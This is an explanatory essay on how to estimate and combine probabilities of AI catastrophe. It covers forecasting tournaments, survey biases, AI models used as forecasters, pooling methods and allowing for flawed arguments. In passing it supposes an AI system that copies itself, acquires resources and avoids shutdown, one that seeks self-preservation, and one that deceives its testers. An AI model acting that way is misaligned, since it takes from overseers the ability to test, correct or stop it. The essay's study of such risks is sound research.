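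The "1 in X" survey's answer for extinction from any cause, 1 in 15 million, is much too low. Superforecasters and experts agreed on about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, for natural causes alone, and the usual lifespan of mammal species suggests something like 1 in 14,000 by 2100. Both are hundreds of times higher. So the survey's method almost certainly pushed that answer below any reasonable figure, and it probably did the same for AI, though the 2% from the other method could still be too high.

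Examples don't always lower an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is one person's answer to one question, but such questions have known answers, so researchers can use them to test which format makes people more accurate. Karger said the institute had begun such an experiment.

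As of that September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" method on superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A skeptical reader replied that the effect could be much smaller and still be large. If the method reduced the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, their estimate would be 1 in 33,000.

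The tournament's results make such a collapse less likely. Superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2030 a median of 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, and AI experts gave 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, so both groups were able to write very small percentages when they believed them. This suggests that they didn't choose 3% just because it was the smallest number that came to mind, though their figures for 2100 might still change if the question were asked in a different format.

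### What the concerned and the skeptical disagreed about

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of the tournament's participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this in a smaller project, using what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. For eight weeks, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics worked together to find out why they disagreed.

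Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading danger. The institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so their answers don't show what experts or forecasters in general believe.

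People quote the project's results in several ways. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the two groups' median probabilities of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as 25% and 0.10% at the start and 20% and 0.12% at the end. The ratio between the groups therefore fell from 250 to about 170. In the interview, Karger uses the starting figures and compares them with "6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters" in the tournament. Those tournament figures were for extinction from any cause. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

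The definitions differ too. The tournament asked about extinction, while the collaboration also counted a collapse that keeps the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The collaboration didn't count a future in which AI rules over a large and prosperous human population, which many people would consider an existential catastrophe.

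Lack of engagement doesn't explain much of the gap between the groups. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well, but they still barely converged. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which wasn't one of the skeptics' arguments.

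The institute also looked for cruxes, which are questions about the near future whose answers would change people's minds about the more distant future. The best crux for bringing the groups' views closer together was whether, by 2030, the evaluation group METR or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

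A coherent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a 1% chance of the finding would take a skeptic to 1%, then not getting it should take them to about 0.091%, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% = 0.1%. Most skeptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing by 2030. For a typical pair of one concerned and one skeptical participant, the answer to this question would on average reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2. (Summaries also give the gap as 20 or 25 points, depending on whether they use the final or the initial medians.)

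The groups disagreed mostly about the more distant future. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the skeptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But asked when AI would become the main force determining what happens in the world, with as much power over people as people have over other species, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

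The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years are much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the skeptics gave 30%. Karger infers that much of the disagreement is about timing. Timing probably explains some of the difference, but the question also covered milder outcomes, such as AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable. If the skeptics' 30% reflected the same risk every year, they would put the chance of such an outcome before 2100 at about 2.7%, more than twenty times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. They must expect either that most of the danger will come later or that most of the bad outcomes will fall short of an existential catastrophe, and these figures don't show which.

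Rosenberg and colleagues also found a difference in outlook that went beyond AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted demonstrations. This difference resembles the choice of a reference class, and near-term results won't easily settle it. The skeptics were not indifferent to the risk, however, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

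### Who answers, and what they might gain or lose

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers for a living and to answer surveys about them. Suppose 900 of a country's 1,000 AI researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other 100 put it at 20%. If 5% of the first group and half of the second answer a survey, it will collect 45 answers of 1% and 50 of 20%. The survey's median will be 20% and its mean 11%, although the median among all 1,000 researchers is 1% and the mean is 2.9%.

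The tournament's experts may well have been unusual in this way. They came from laboratories, universities and think tanks, but also through the organizers' own networks, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger calls them a convenience sample. But he also suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend four months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were serious, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than those who didn't.

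Experts can also give low estimates because they haven't thought about the question. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case surveys of the whole field understate the probability informed experts would give. Or people who already worry may read the arguments, while skeptics see no reason to. The adversarial collaboration is weak evidence for the second explanation, because the skeptics in it spent weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their estimates. But the institute had picked them for their very low estimates,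 so they may have been unusually hard to persuade.

Social pressure could also push estimates up or down. A professor may give a low number to avoid sounding alarmist, and someone whose friends all work on AI safety may give a high one to avoid sounding complacent. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asks whether superforecasters' experience with prediction markets biases their estimates downward, and whether experts subconsciously protect their reputations. Anonymous usernames, which most people in the tournament seem to have used, should reduce the effect of reputation, but they can't remove people's existing habits.

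Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI. This might reflect conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that people would treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Either way, the members of a close community don't form their estimates independently, so they can all be wrong together.

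Karger warns against assuming that the true risk lies between the experts' estimates and the superforecasters' lower ones, because both groups could be wrong in the same direction. He recommends checking whether a decision would change if the risk were 0.3% instead of 3%. If it would, the person deciding should be less confident in that decision.

### AI models as forecasters

Researchers can put the same question to AI models every week, whereas human forecasters may get bored or drop out. The Automated AI Risk Outlook gives a 6% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, three times the expert panel's median of 2%. The 6% is the median of four models' answers in September 2026, which ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5, below the expert median, to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. When each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months, the forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

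The Forecasting Research Institute supports the use of models by noting that one of them matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But that model, like human superforecasters, has no track record of forecasting extinction. The four models also provide fewer than four independent forecasts, because two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about "future AI advances" on November 6. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction and has no deadline, so the 10% isn't comparable with the Outlook's 6%.

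If the models had reached their answers independently, the average would have a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points, which is too precise to be plausible for such an uncertain question. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, and choices that developers made in training. In 18% of cases, the model's short explanation of its answer mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The models may therefore agree because they were trained on the same texts.

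Giving models more time to reason hardly changed their estimates, which also fits the idea that they were recalling a figure, though it did raise the upper limit of their 90% confidence ranges. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones but didn't give higher estimates. The closer agreement could arise if newer models shared more of their training data.

The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. This increase is harder to explain as models repeating their training data. The higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of what AI can do, or more training on writing by people who worry about it. Kauk suggests training models without any published estimates and checking whether their answers stay the same.

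## Combining different estimates into one number

Researchers' answers to AI Impacts' question about "future AI advances" had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People who collect estimates usually want a single number, and the way they combine the estimates can change that number by more than a factor of ten.

### Three kinds of average

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, 1% and 40%. The mean is their sum divided by three, or 13.7%. The median is the middle answer, 1%. The geometric mean of odds is the cube root of the product of the three odds. The odds are 0.001001, 0.0101 and 0.667, and their product is 0.00000674. The cube root is 0.0189, which is a probability of about 1.9%. Forecasters also call this averaging the log odds, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds.

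The mean is nearly 14 times the median. The table shows what happens if one of the forecasters gives a more extreme answer.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1% | 0.19% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 80% | 27.0% | 1% | 3.3% |

If the least worried forecaster's estimate falls by a factor of a thousand, the mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean of odds falls tenfold. The median is the same in all three rows. Its insensitivity to extreme estimates protects it from a single careless answer, but also hides how high the highest estimate is.

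A forum essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues for the mean, partly because probabilities have to add up. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The mean gives each event 33.3%, as it should. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, and these add up to only about 97%. A forecaster could scale the figures up to 100%, but then the probability of the first event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

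The mean forecast also never gets a worse Brier score than the forecasters' average score. If two people say 10% and 50% and the event happens, they score 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.53, while their mean forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If the event doesn't happen, their average score is 0.13 and the mean forecast scores 0.09. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which is about AI forecasters, points out that the proof of this doesn't work for averaged log odds. In its tests, averaging log odds sometimes helped but didn't consistently beat the plain mean.

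A reply to the forum essay gives an example on the other side. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another reply uses the same numbers in a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate how likely someone is to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine judge by the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. Nobody could distinguish the two cases by the numbers alone. With AI, too, a lot depends on whether the people with very high or very low estimates know something that the others don't.

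On ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric mean of odds has been slightly more accurate than the median or the mean. For about 850 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, it had a Brier score of 0.116 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts made a bigger difference than the choice of average.

### Pooling people and averaging possibilities

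Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each method gives the correct probability. The mean is correct when the estimates describe alternative cases, only one of which is real. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the probability that the claim is true is the mean, 55%.

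When forecasters have independent evidence about the same case, the right combined estimate can fall outside the range of their individual estimates. Suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each then finds separate evidence that brings them down to 25%. Someone who had all the evidence would be at 10%. But if both had started at 10% and gone up to 25%, someone with all the evidence would be at 50%. Both experts end at 25% in each case, so we can't tell from their estimates alone how to combine them.

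The geometric mean of odds is exactly right in fewer situations. Tammet and colleagues show that it works for two forecasters who start from 50% and have independent evidence, if both overstate their log odds by a factor of two. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who study the same coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in another 100. Combining their beliefs about the coin's bias geometrically gives the belief one person would hold after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200, so the combined belief is centred correctly but understates the evidence. For predicting the next toss, however, the plain mean of their probabilities is close to correct. Similarly, if one laboratory finds 1 dangerous failure in 1,000 tests of an AI model and another finds 40 in a separate 1,000, the combined rate is 41 in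 2,000, or 2.05%. This equals the mean of the two rates, while the geometric mean of odds would give 0.64%.

Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers, so their estimates are far from independent. They disagree largely about what the evidence means. A reader who thinks one of the three forecasters above is roughly right, but has no idea which, should treat the estimates as equally likely alternatives and use their mean, 13.7%. A reader who thinks all three are making noisy guesses from the same evidence has more reason to use the median or the geometric mean of odds.

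When one person is unsure which scenario is true, she has to average the risks, weighting each by how likely she thinks that scenario is. Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is easy to make safe, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a 50% chance that it is hard, with a 49% risk. Her probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 49% = 25%, so she should expect 250 catastrophes in 1,000 such situations. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, and if she offered bets on a catastrophe at those odds, she would expect to lose money.

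### How an essay "dissolved" the risk to 1.6%

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) started a dispute over this distinction. A writer with a background in health economics posted the essay as Froolow, and Open Philanthropy's copy is credited to Alex Bates. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence is built and offered prizes for arguments that changed its mind.

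Froolow surveyed 42 people from blogs and forums where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. Assuming that general AI had been invented, respondents gave a probability for each of six steps modeled on Carlsmith's premises. The average answers ranged from 57% for AI gaining enough power to disempower nearly everyone to 97.2% for strong incentives to build and use it. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%, while respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

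The essay argues that 18.7% is misleading because it ignores how much people disagreed about each step. To include that disagreement, Froolow borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why nobody has found alien civilizations:

1. Pick one respondent's answer to the first step at random.
2. Do the same for each of the other steps, which will usually mean picking different people.
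3. Multiply the six answers.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times.

Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% of runs gave 50% or more. Low answers have a large effect because the answers are multiplied together, so high ones can't cancel them out. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds of all 5,000 results. Froolow concluded that the real risk was almost ten times lower than most experts believed.

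### The objection and the reply

Several readers objected to the last step because the essay describes the runs as possible worlds we might be living in, so the probability of catastrophe should be their plain mean, as it was for Maya. That mean is about 9.6%. One reader pointed out that 7.6% of the runs gave a risk above 35%. Those runs alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7 percentage points, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%.

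The mean can be calculated without the simulation, because when steps are independent, the expected value of their product equals the product of their expected values. Multiplying the plain mean answers for the six steps gives 9.7%, almost exactly the mean of the 5,000 runs. The 18.7% was higher because Froolow averaged the answers to each step using the geometric mean of odds, which exceeds the plain mean when most answers are high and a few are very low. The 1.6% was lower because Froolow then applied the same kind of average to the products, many of which were close to zero. The "dissolving" therefore comes mostly from the choice of average and very little from the ranges.

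Froolow replied that either average was defensible and only weakly preferred the geometric one. Froolow's main point was that people should look at the whole distribution, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different plans. Froolow compared this to buying a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that the risk is 50% if an electrician named Smith did the wiring and 1% otherwise. The owner should find out who did the wiring, then replace it if it was Smith or stop paying for expensive insurance if it wasn't.

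This is a good argument for finding out which world we live in, but it doesn't support the 1.6%. For the overall risk to be 10%, the chance that Smith did the wiring must be about 18%. Until the owner finds out who did it, a fair premium for a year's insurance is 10% of the value of the house. An insurer who used the geometric mean of odds would charge 2.3%, and would go bankrupt if it insured many such houses.

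The 1.6% figure is also not a good summary of what the respondents believed. Almost all of them put the overall risk higher, as Froolow acknowledged. The figure depended heavily on a few extreme answers, and it rose to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step.

### Steps that share a cause

The simulation also assumed that the steps were independent, since it usually took each answer from a different person. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, with both values equally likely. If the two chances are independent, the four equally likely values for the overall risk are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, the same as 50% multiplied by 50%, so the ranges make no difference to the mean.

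Now suppose the chances of both steps depend on the same hidden fact, such as whether AI systems can easily deceive the people testing them. Both chances are 10% or both are 90%, and the two cases are equally likely. The risk is then 1% or 81%, with a mean of 41%. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, which understates the risk by 16 percentage points. With six such steps, the risk is 1.6% if the chances are independent and 26.6% if they are perfectly correlated.

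A forecaster can get the right answer without using ranges by updating after each step, which Silver didn't do when he forecast Trump's nomination. In the two-step example, if the first step happens, the chance of each step is probably 90% rather than 10%. The second step then has a probability of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, so the probability of both steps is 50% × 82% = 41%. Thinking about ranges is still useful because it can reveal a shared cause that the forecaster has overlooked.

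Correlation can also lower the risk. If one step has a 90% chance exactly when the other has a 10% chance, the risk is always 9%. Something like this could happen if developers became more careful about releasing AI systems after finding that safe ones were hard to build. Forecasters therefore need to work out whether the correlation raises or lowers the risk before correcting for it.

When Froolow multiplied each survey respondent's own six answers, instead of mixing answers from different people, the mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, though missing answers may account for a little of the difference. People who gave high probabilities for some steps tended to give high ones for others. An extreme example shows why mixing their answers lowers the mean. If one person gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99%, their own answers multiply to one in a million and 94%, with a mean of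 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of 2.6%.

Froolow checked the correlations between answers and judged them too weak to overturn the conclusion that low-risk worlds were common. That may be right, but the correlations still nearly doubled the mean. It is harder to tell whether the steps themselves are linked, because some people may be optimistic about every step by temperament. But if people's answers come from different overall views of AI, each person's answers should be kept together, and mixing them with other people's creates views that nobody holds.

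### The spread inside a group

A single figure for a group also doesn't show how much its members disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the 88 superforecasters had a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, but their highest estimate was about 100 billion times their lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The AI experts' estimates varied less, but apart from two much lower answers, they were still spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The experts' estimates for 2030 varied more, by a factor of roughly 10 billion.

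A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, and their choice of number affects the result. Suppose nine people say 5% and one says 0%. Changing the zero to 1%, as Froolow did, gives an average of 4.3%. Changing it to one in a billion gives 0.9%.

A single very high answer can distort the mean. If 99 people say 0.1% and one person carelessly writes 90%, the mean is about 1%, ten times what everyone else said. A few extreme answers, high or low, barely change the median, so it is a reasonable choice for surveys where some people may have misread the question.

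### Pushing forecasts toward 0 or 1

After combining the estimates, some forecasting teams extremize the result by raising its odds to a power, usually written γ (gamma). If γ is above 1, probabilities under 50% go down and those over 50% go up. With γ = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%.

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, review the reasons for extremizing a combined forecast, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. When the true probability is near 0 or 1, people's errors tend to push their estimates toward the middle. Forecasters who know they are missing information also give less extreme estimates, even though the group as a whole may have most of that information. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament with more than 2,000 forecasters, researchers found that extremizing improved the combined forecasts, although in some cases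 the best adjustment was toward the middle. Experts' forecasts needed less extremizing than other people's, and medians needed less than means.

The right value of γ is hard to know in advance. For the same euro-area inflation figure in 2001, Han and Budescu found that one forecaster would have scored best with γ = 0.62 and another with γ = 3.91, but they could calculate this only after the figure was published. On the Metaculus questions, γ = 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its average logarithmic penalty from 0.370 to 0.386. The logarithmic penalty is more informative for forecasts close to zero.

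The same adjustment shrinks small probabilities by a much larger factor. At γ = 1.5, 10% becomes 3.6% and 1% becomes 0.1%. Testing whether that tenfold cut improves accuracy would take a very large set of resolved questions, none of which would be about human extinction.

Pushing estimates away from 50% is also a problem because forecasters of rare events usually start from a much lower number. Suppose two experts both begin at 0.1% for an AI catastrophe, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 1%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would estimate about 9%. Extremizing the experts' shared estimate with γ = 2 would instead lower it to 0.01%, about 900 times too low.

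Some evidence favors lowering small estimates. Han and Budescu cite several studies in which people overestimated the chances of rare events. If people forecasting an AI catastrophe do the same, a downward correction would make their estimates more accurate. But their estimates also vary with the wording and format of the question, and nobody has measured the overall error for events like an AI catastrophe. Until someone does, it is better to leave the pooled estimates as they are.

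### Which summary to use

The median best summarizes what a typical member of a group thinks. It is less suitable for deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because the expected loss depends on the mean. Published figures for AI risk are usually medians, and when a minority gives much higher estimates, the median is below the mean. Calculating an expected loss from the median ignores how high the minority's estimates are.

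A decision-maker doesn't have to trust every forecaster equally, though. Suppose a minister has estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 40%, and gives the most worried forecaster a tenth as much weight as each of the others. Her mean is then 2.4%, compared with 13.7% if she weighted them equally. To get down to 1%, she would have to give that forecaster only about 1% of the total weight. She should ask whether she is that sure the forecaster is wrong, which is a more useful question than which average is best in general.

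For ordinary questions that will soon resolve, the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default, and teams can choose γ from their own past results. For a calculation with several steps, the analyst should multiply each person's probabilities together and then average the products across people, unless there is good reason to treat the steps as independent.

Whichever combined figure they highlight, researchers should publish the individual answers with names removed. If they can't, they should at least give the number of respondents, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the mean, and how many people answered zero. In surveys with several steps, they should keep each person's answers together so that others can check for shared causes. The Forecasting Research Institute published the individual forecasts from its tournament, which let outsiders measure the spread among its superforecasters.

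## Allowing for the chance that the analysis is wrong

Pooling estimates can cancel out mistakes that forecasters make separately, but not a mistake in an argument they all rely on. A risk calculation can't fully include the chance that it is wrong, so readers have to allow for that chance themselves. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how to do this in *Probing the Improbable*.

### The rule

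Suppose an engineer's report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The engineer has really estimated the chance of catastrophe if the argument in the report is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the overall probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possible flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million to the engineer's one in a billion, making the total about a thousand times what the engineer calculated. Lowering the engineer's figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The same applies when experts call something impossible, because they mean it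 is impossible if their beliefs are correct.

Let p be the argument's own estimate of the risk, q the chance that the argument is flawed, and r the risk if it is. The rule gives a total risk of (1 − q)p + qr, which is easier to use when written as p + q(r − p). Allowing for a flaw moves the estimate from p toward r by a fraction q of the difference, so it raises the estimate only if r is higher than p. The table uses a 30% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk if there is one.

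| Argument's own figure | After allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 15.5% |
| 95% | 68% |

For someone who argues that catastrophe is 95% likely, the sum is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5% = 68%. Ord and colleagues point out this symmetry. They wrote about arguments for extremely low probabilities, where almost any other value would be higher.

The rule applies to the output of an argument, such as Carlsmith's 5%, which is the product of the probabilities he gave his six premises. It doesn't automatically apply to a person's credence, which should already allow for their doubts. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 as their overall opinion. A reader who raises that figure because the skeptics might be wrong is assuming that they gave that possibility too little weight. The reader may be right, but needs evidence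 about the skeptics to show it.

### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested the rule on physics experiments that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Some worried, for example, that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, near New York, might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions in space for billions of years, and they calculated from the survival of the stars that the risk was below two in a billion per year.

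That argument has around 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. Even if the chance of disaster given a mistake were only 1 in 10,000, the second part of the formula would be three in ten million, or 150 times the published limit.

The safety case for the collider did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the physicists had not allowed for possible bias in survivors' records. Correcting for this gave them a limit of one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original, so the physicists' reassurance was still right. Finding a flaw removes a reason to believe an estimate, but the corrected estimate can be higher or lower.

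The other experiment was the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which critics feared might produce a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. If the argument had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being flawed, and disaster had a one-in-a-trillion chance in that case, the total would be 10⁻²⁴, ten thousand trillion times higher.

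Ord and colleagues also worked backward from what society might accept. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, and the disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, and they thought this too bold to assume without further argument. A defender of the collider could reply that a dangerous black hole would require several unproven theories to be true at once, so the risk would be tiny even without the safety report. That reply is reasonable, but it is a second argument that could also be wrong.

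Additional arguments help if they can fail separately. Mangano and a colleague had offered three: black holes should evaporate, any that didn't should keep an electric charge that would make them detectable in nature, and any that did neither would already have destroyed stars we can see. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if all three rely on an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is at least 1 in 1,000.

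### Setting the two inputs

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often people make mistakes in science and medicine. Researchers had estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even with lives at stake, hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

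These rates differ by a factor of 100 because they count different things. Most of the errors in the 11% were slips in rounding or copying, which rarely affect a paper's conclusion. Someone who uses 11% as the chance that an analysis is flawed must therefore also use a low figure for the risk if it is flawed. Combining the 11% with the risk that follows an error that invalidates the analysis would greatly exaggerate the total.

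It also helps to check separately whether the theory, the model built from it and the calculation are sound. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, more than 100 times too young. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity was supplying additional heat. In 1954 American physicists understood the theory behind their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a force of 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb exploded with 15.

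The calculation in Carlsmith's argument is a multiplication that anyone can check. The theory includes the claim that advanced AI systems will make plans and see power as useful for carrying them out, and the model is his choice of six premises. If a reader gives the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, and the model a 75% chance of being adequate if the theory is, the argument has a 60% chance of being sound and a 40% chance of being flawed. That 40% is far higher than any retraction rate, but there is no record of similar arguments that the reader could use to judge whether it is too high.

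The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to set. It should be what the reader would believe if the argument had never been made. If that is 1%, Carlsmith's 5% falls to 3.4%, and if it is 20%, the 5% rises to 11%. Starting figures from extinct species, dangerous technologies and unequal encounters vary even more widely than that. So for AI, the rule's result depends on the disputed choice of reference class, and the rule can't by itself show whether a mid-sized estimate is too low.

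The rule is much more informative for very low estimates, because rough inputs are enough. Ord and colleagues applied it to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and readers should take an estimate of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The total is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original estimate. By the same reasoning, anyone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at one in a million has to be extremely sure of their argument. If there is even a 1% chance that it is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total is 1 in 10,000.

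Critics worried that this kind of reasoning could forbid anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The reasoning matters only when there is some reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other.

### Calculated and actual reactor accidents

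Nuclear engineers have been calculating the probability of rare accidents for half a century. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 traced how failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators could combine to melt a reactor's core. It estimated the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The world's nuclear power plants have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, which at that rate would mean about one meltdown. Five reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The actual rate is about 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, five times the calculated one. Counting partial melting at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would make it higher.

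Defenders of the study have good replies. The study analyzed two American reactors, whereas Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. The three Fukushima reactors failed because of one tsunami, so they count as one accident, which makes three accidents in total. If the true rate implies one, chance alone would produce three or more about 8% of the time. The United States has had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the rate the study calculated, the chance of at least one was 22%, so the American record is only weak evidence against the study. The study also drew attention to small leaks and human error, which both played a part at Three Mile Island.

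The tsunami is still a serious problem for the method because it knocked out the backup power for several reactors at once, which a calculation that treats each reactor separately would miss. Counting the three meltdowns as one accident makes the statistics fairer, but it also means accepting that the reactors failed from a shared cause.

In 1978, before any of these accidents, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis told the commission that it couldn't determine whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study's margins of error were "greatly understated". The record since then supports that conclusion, because the calculated rate could be right for some reactors and several times too low for others.

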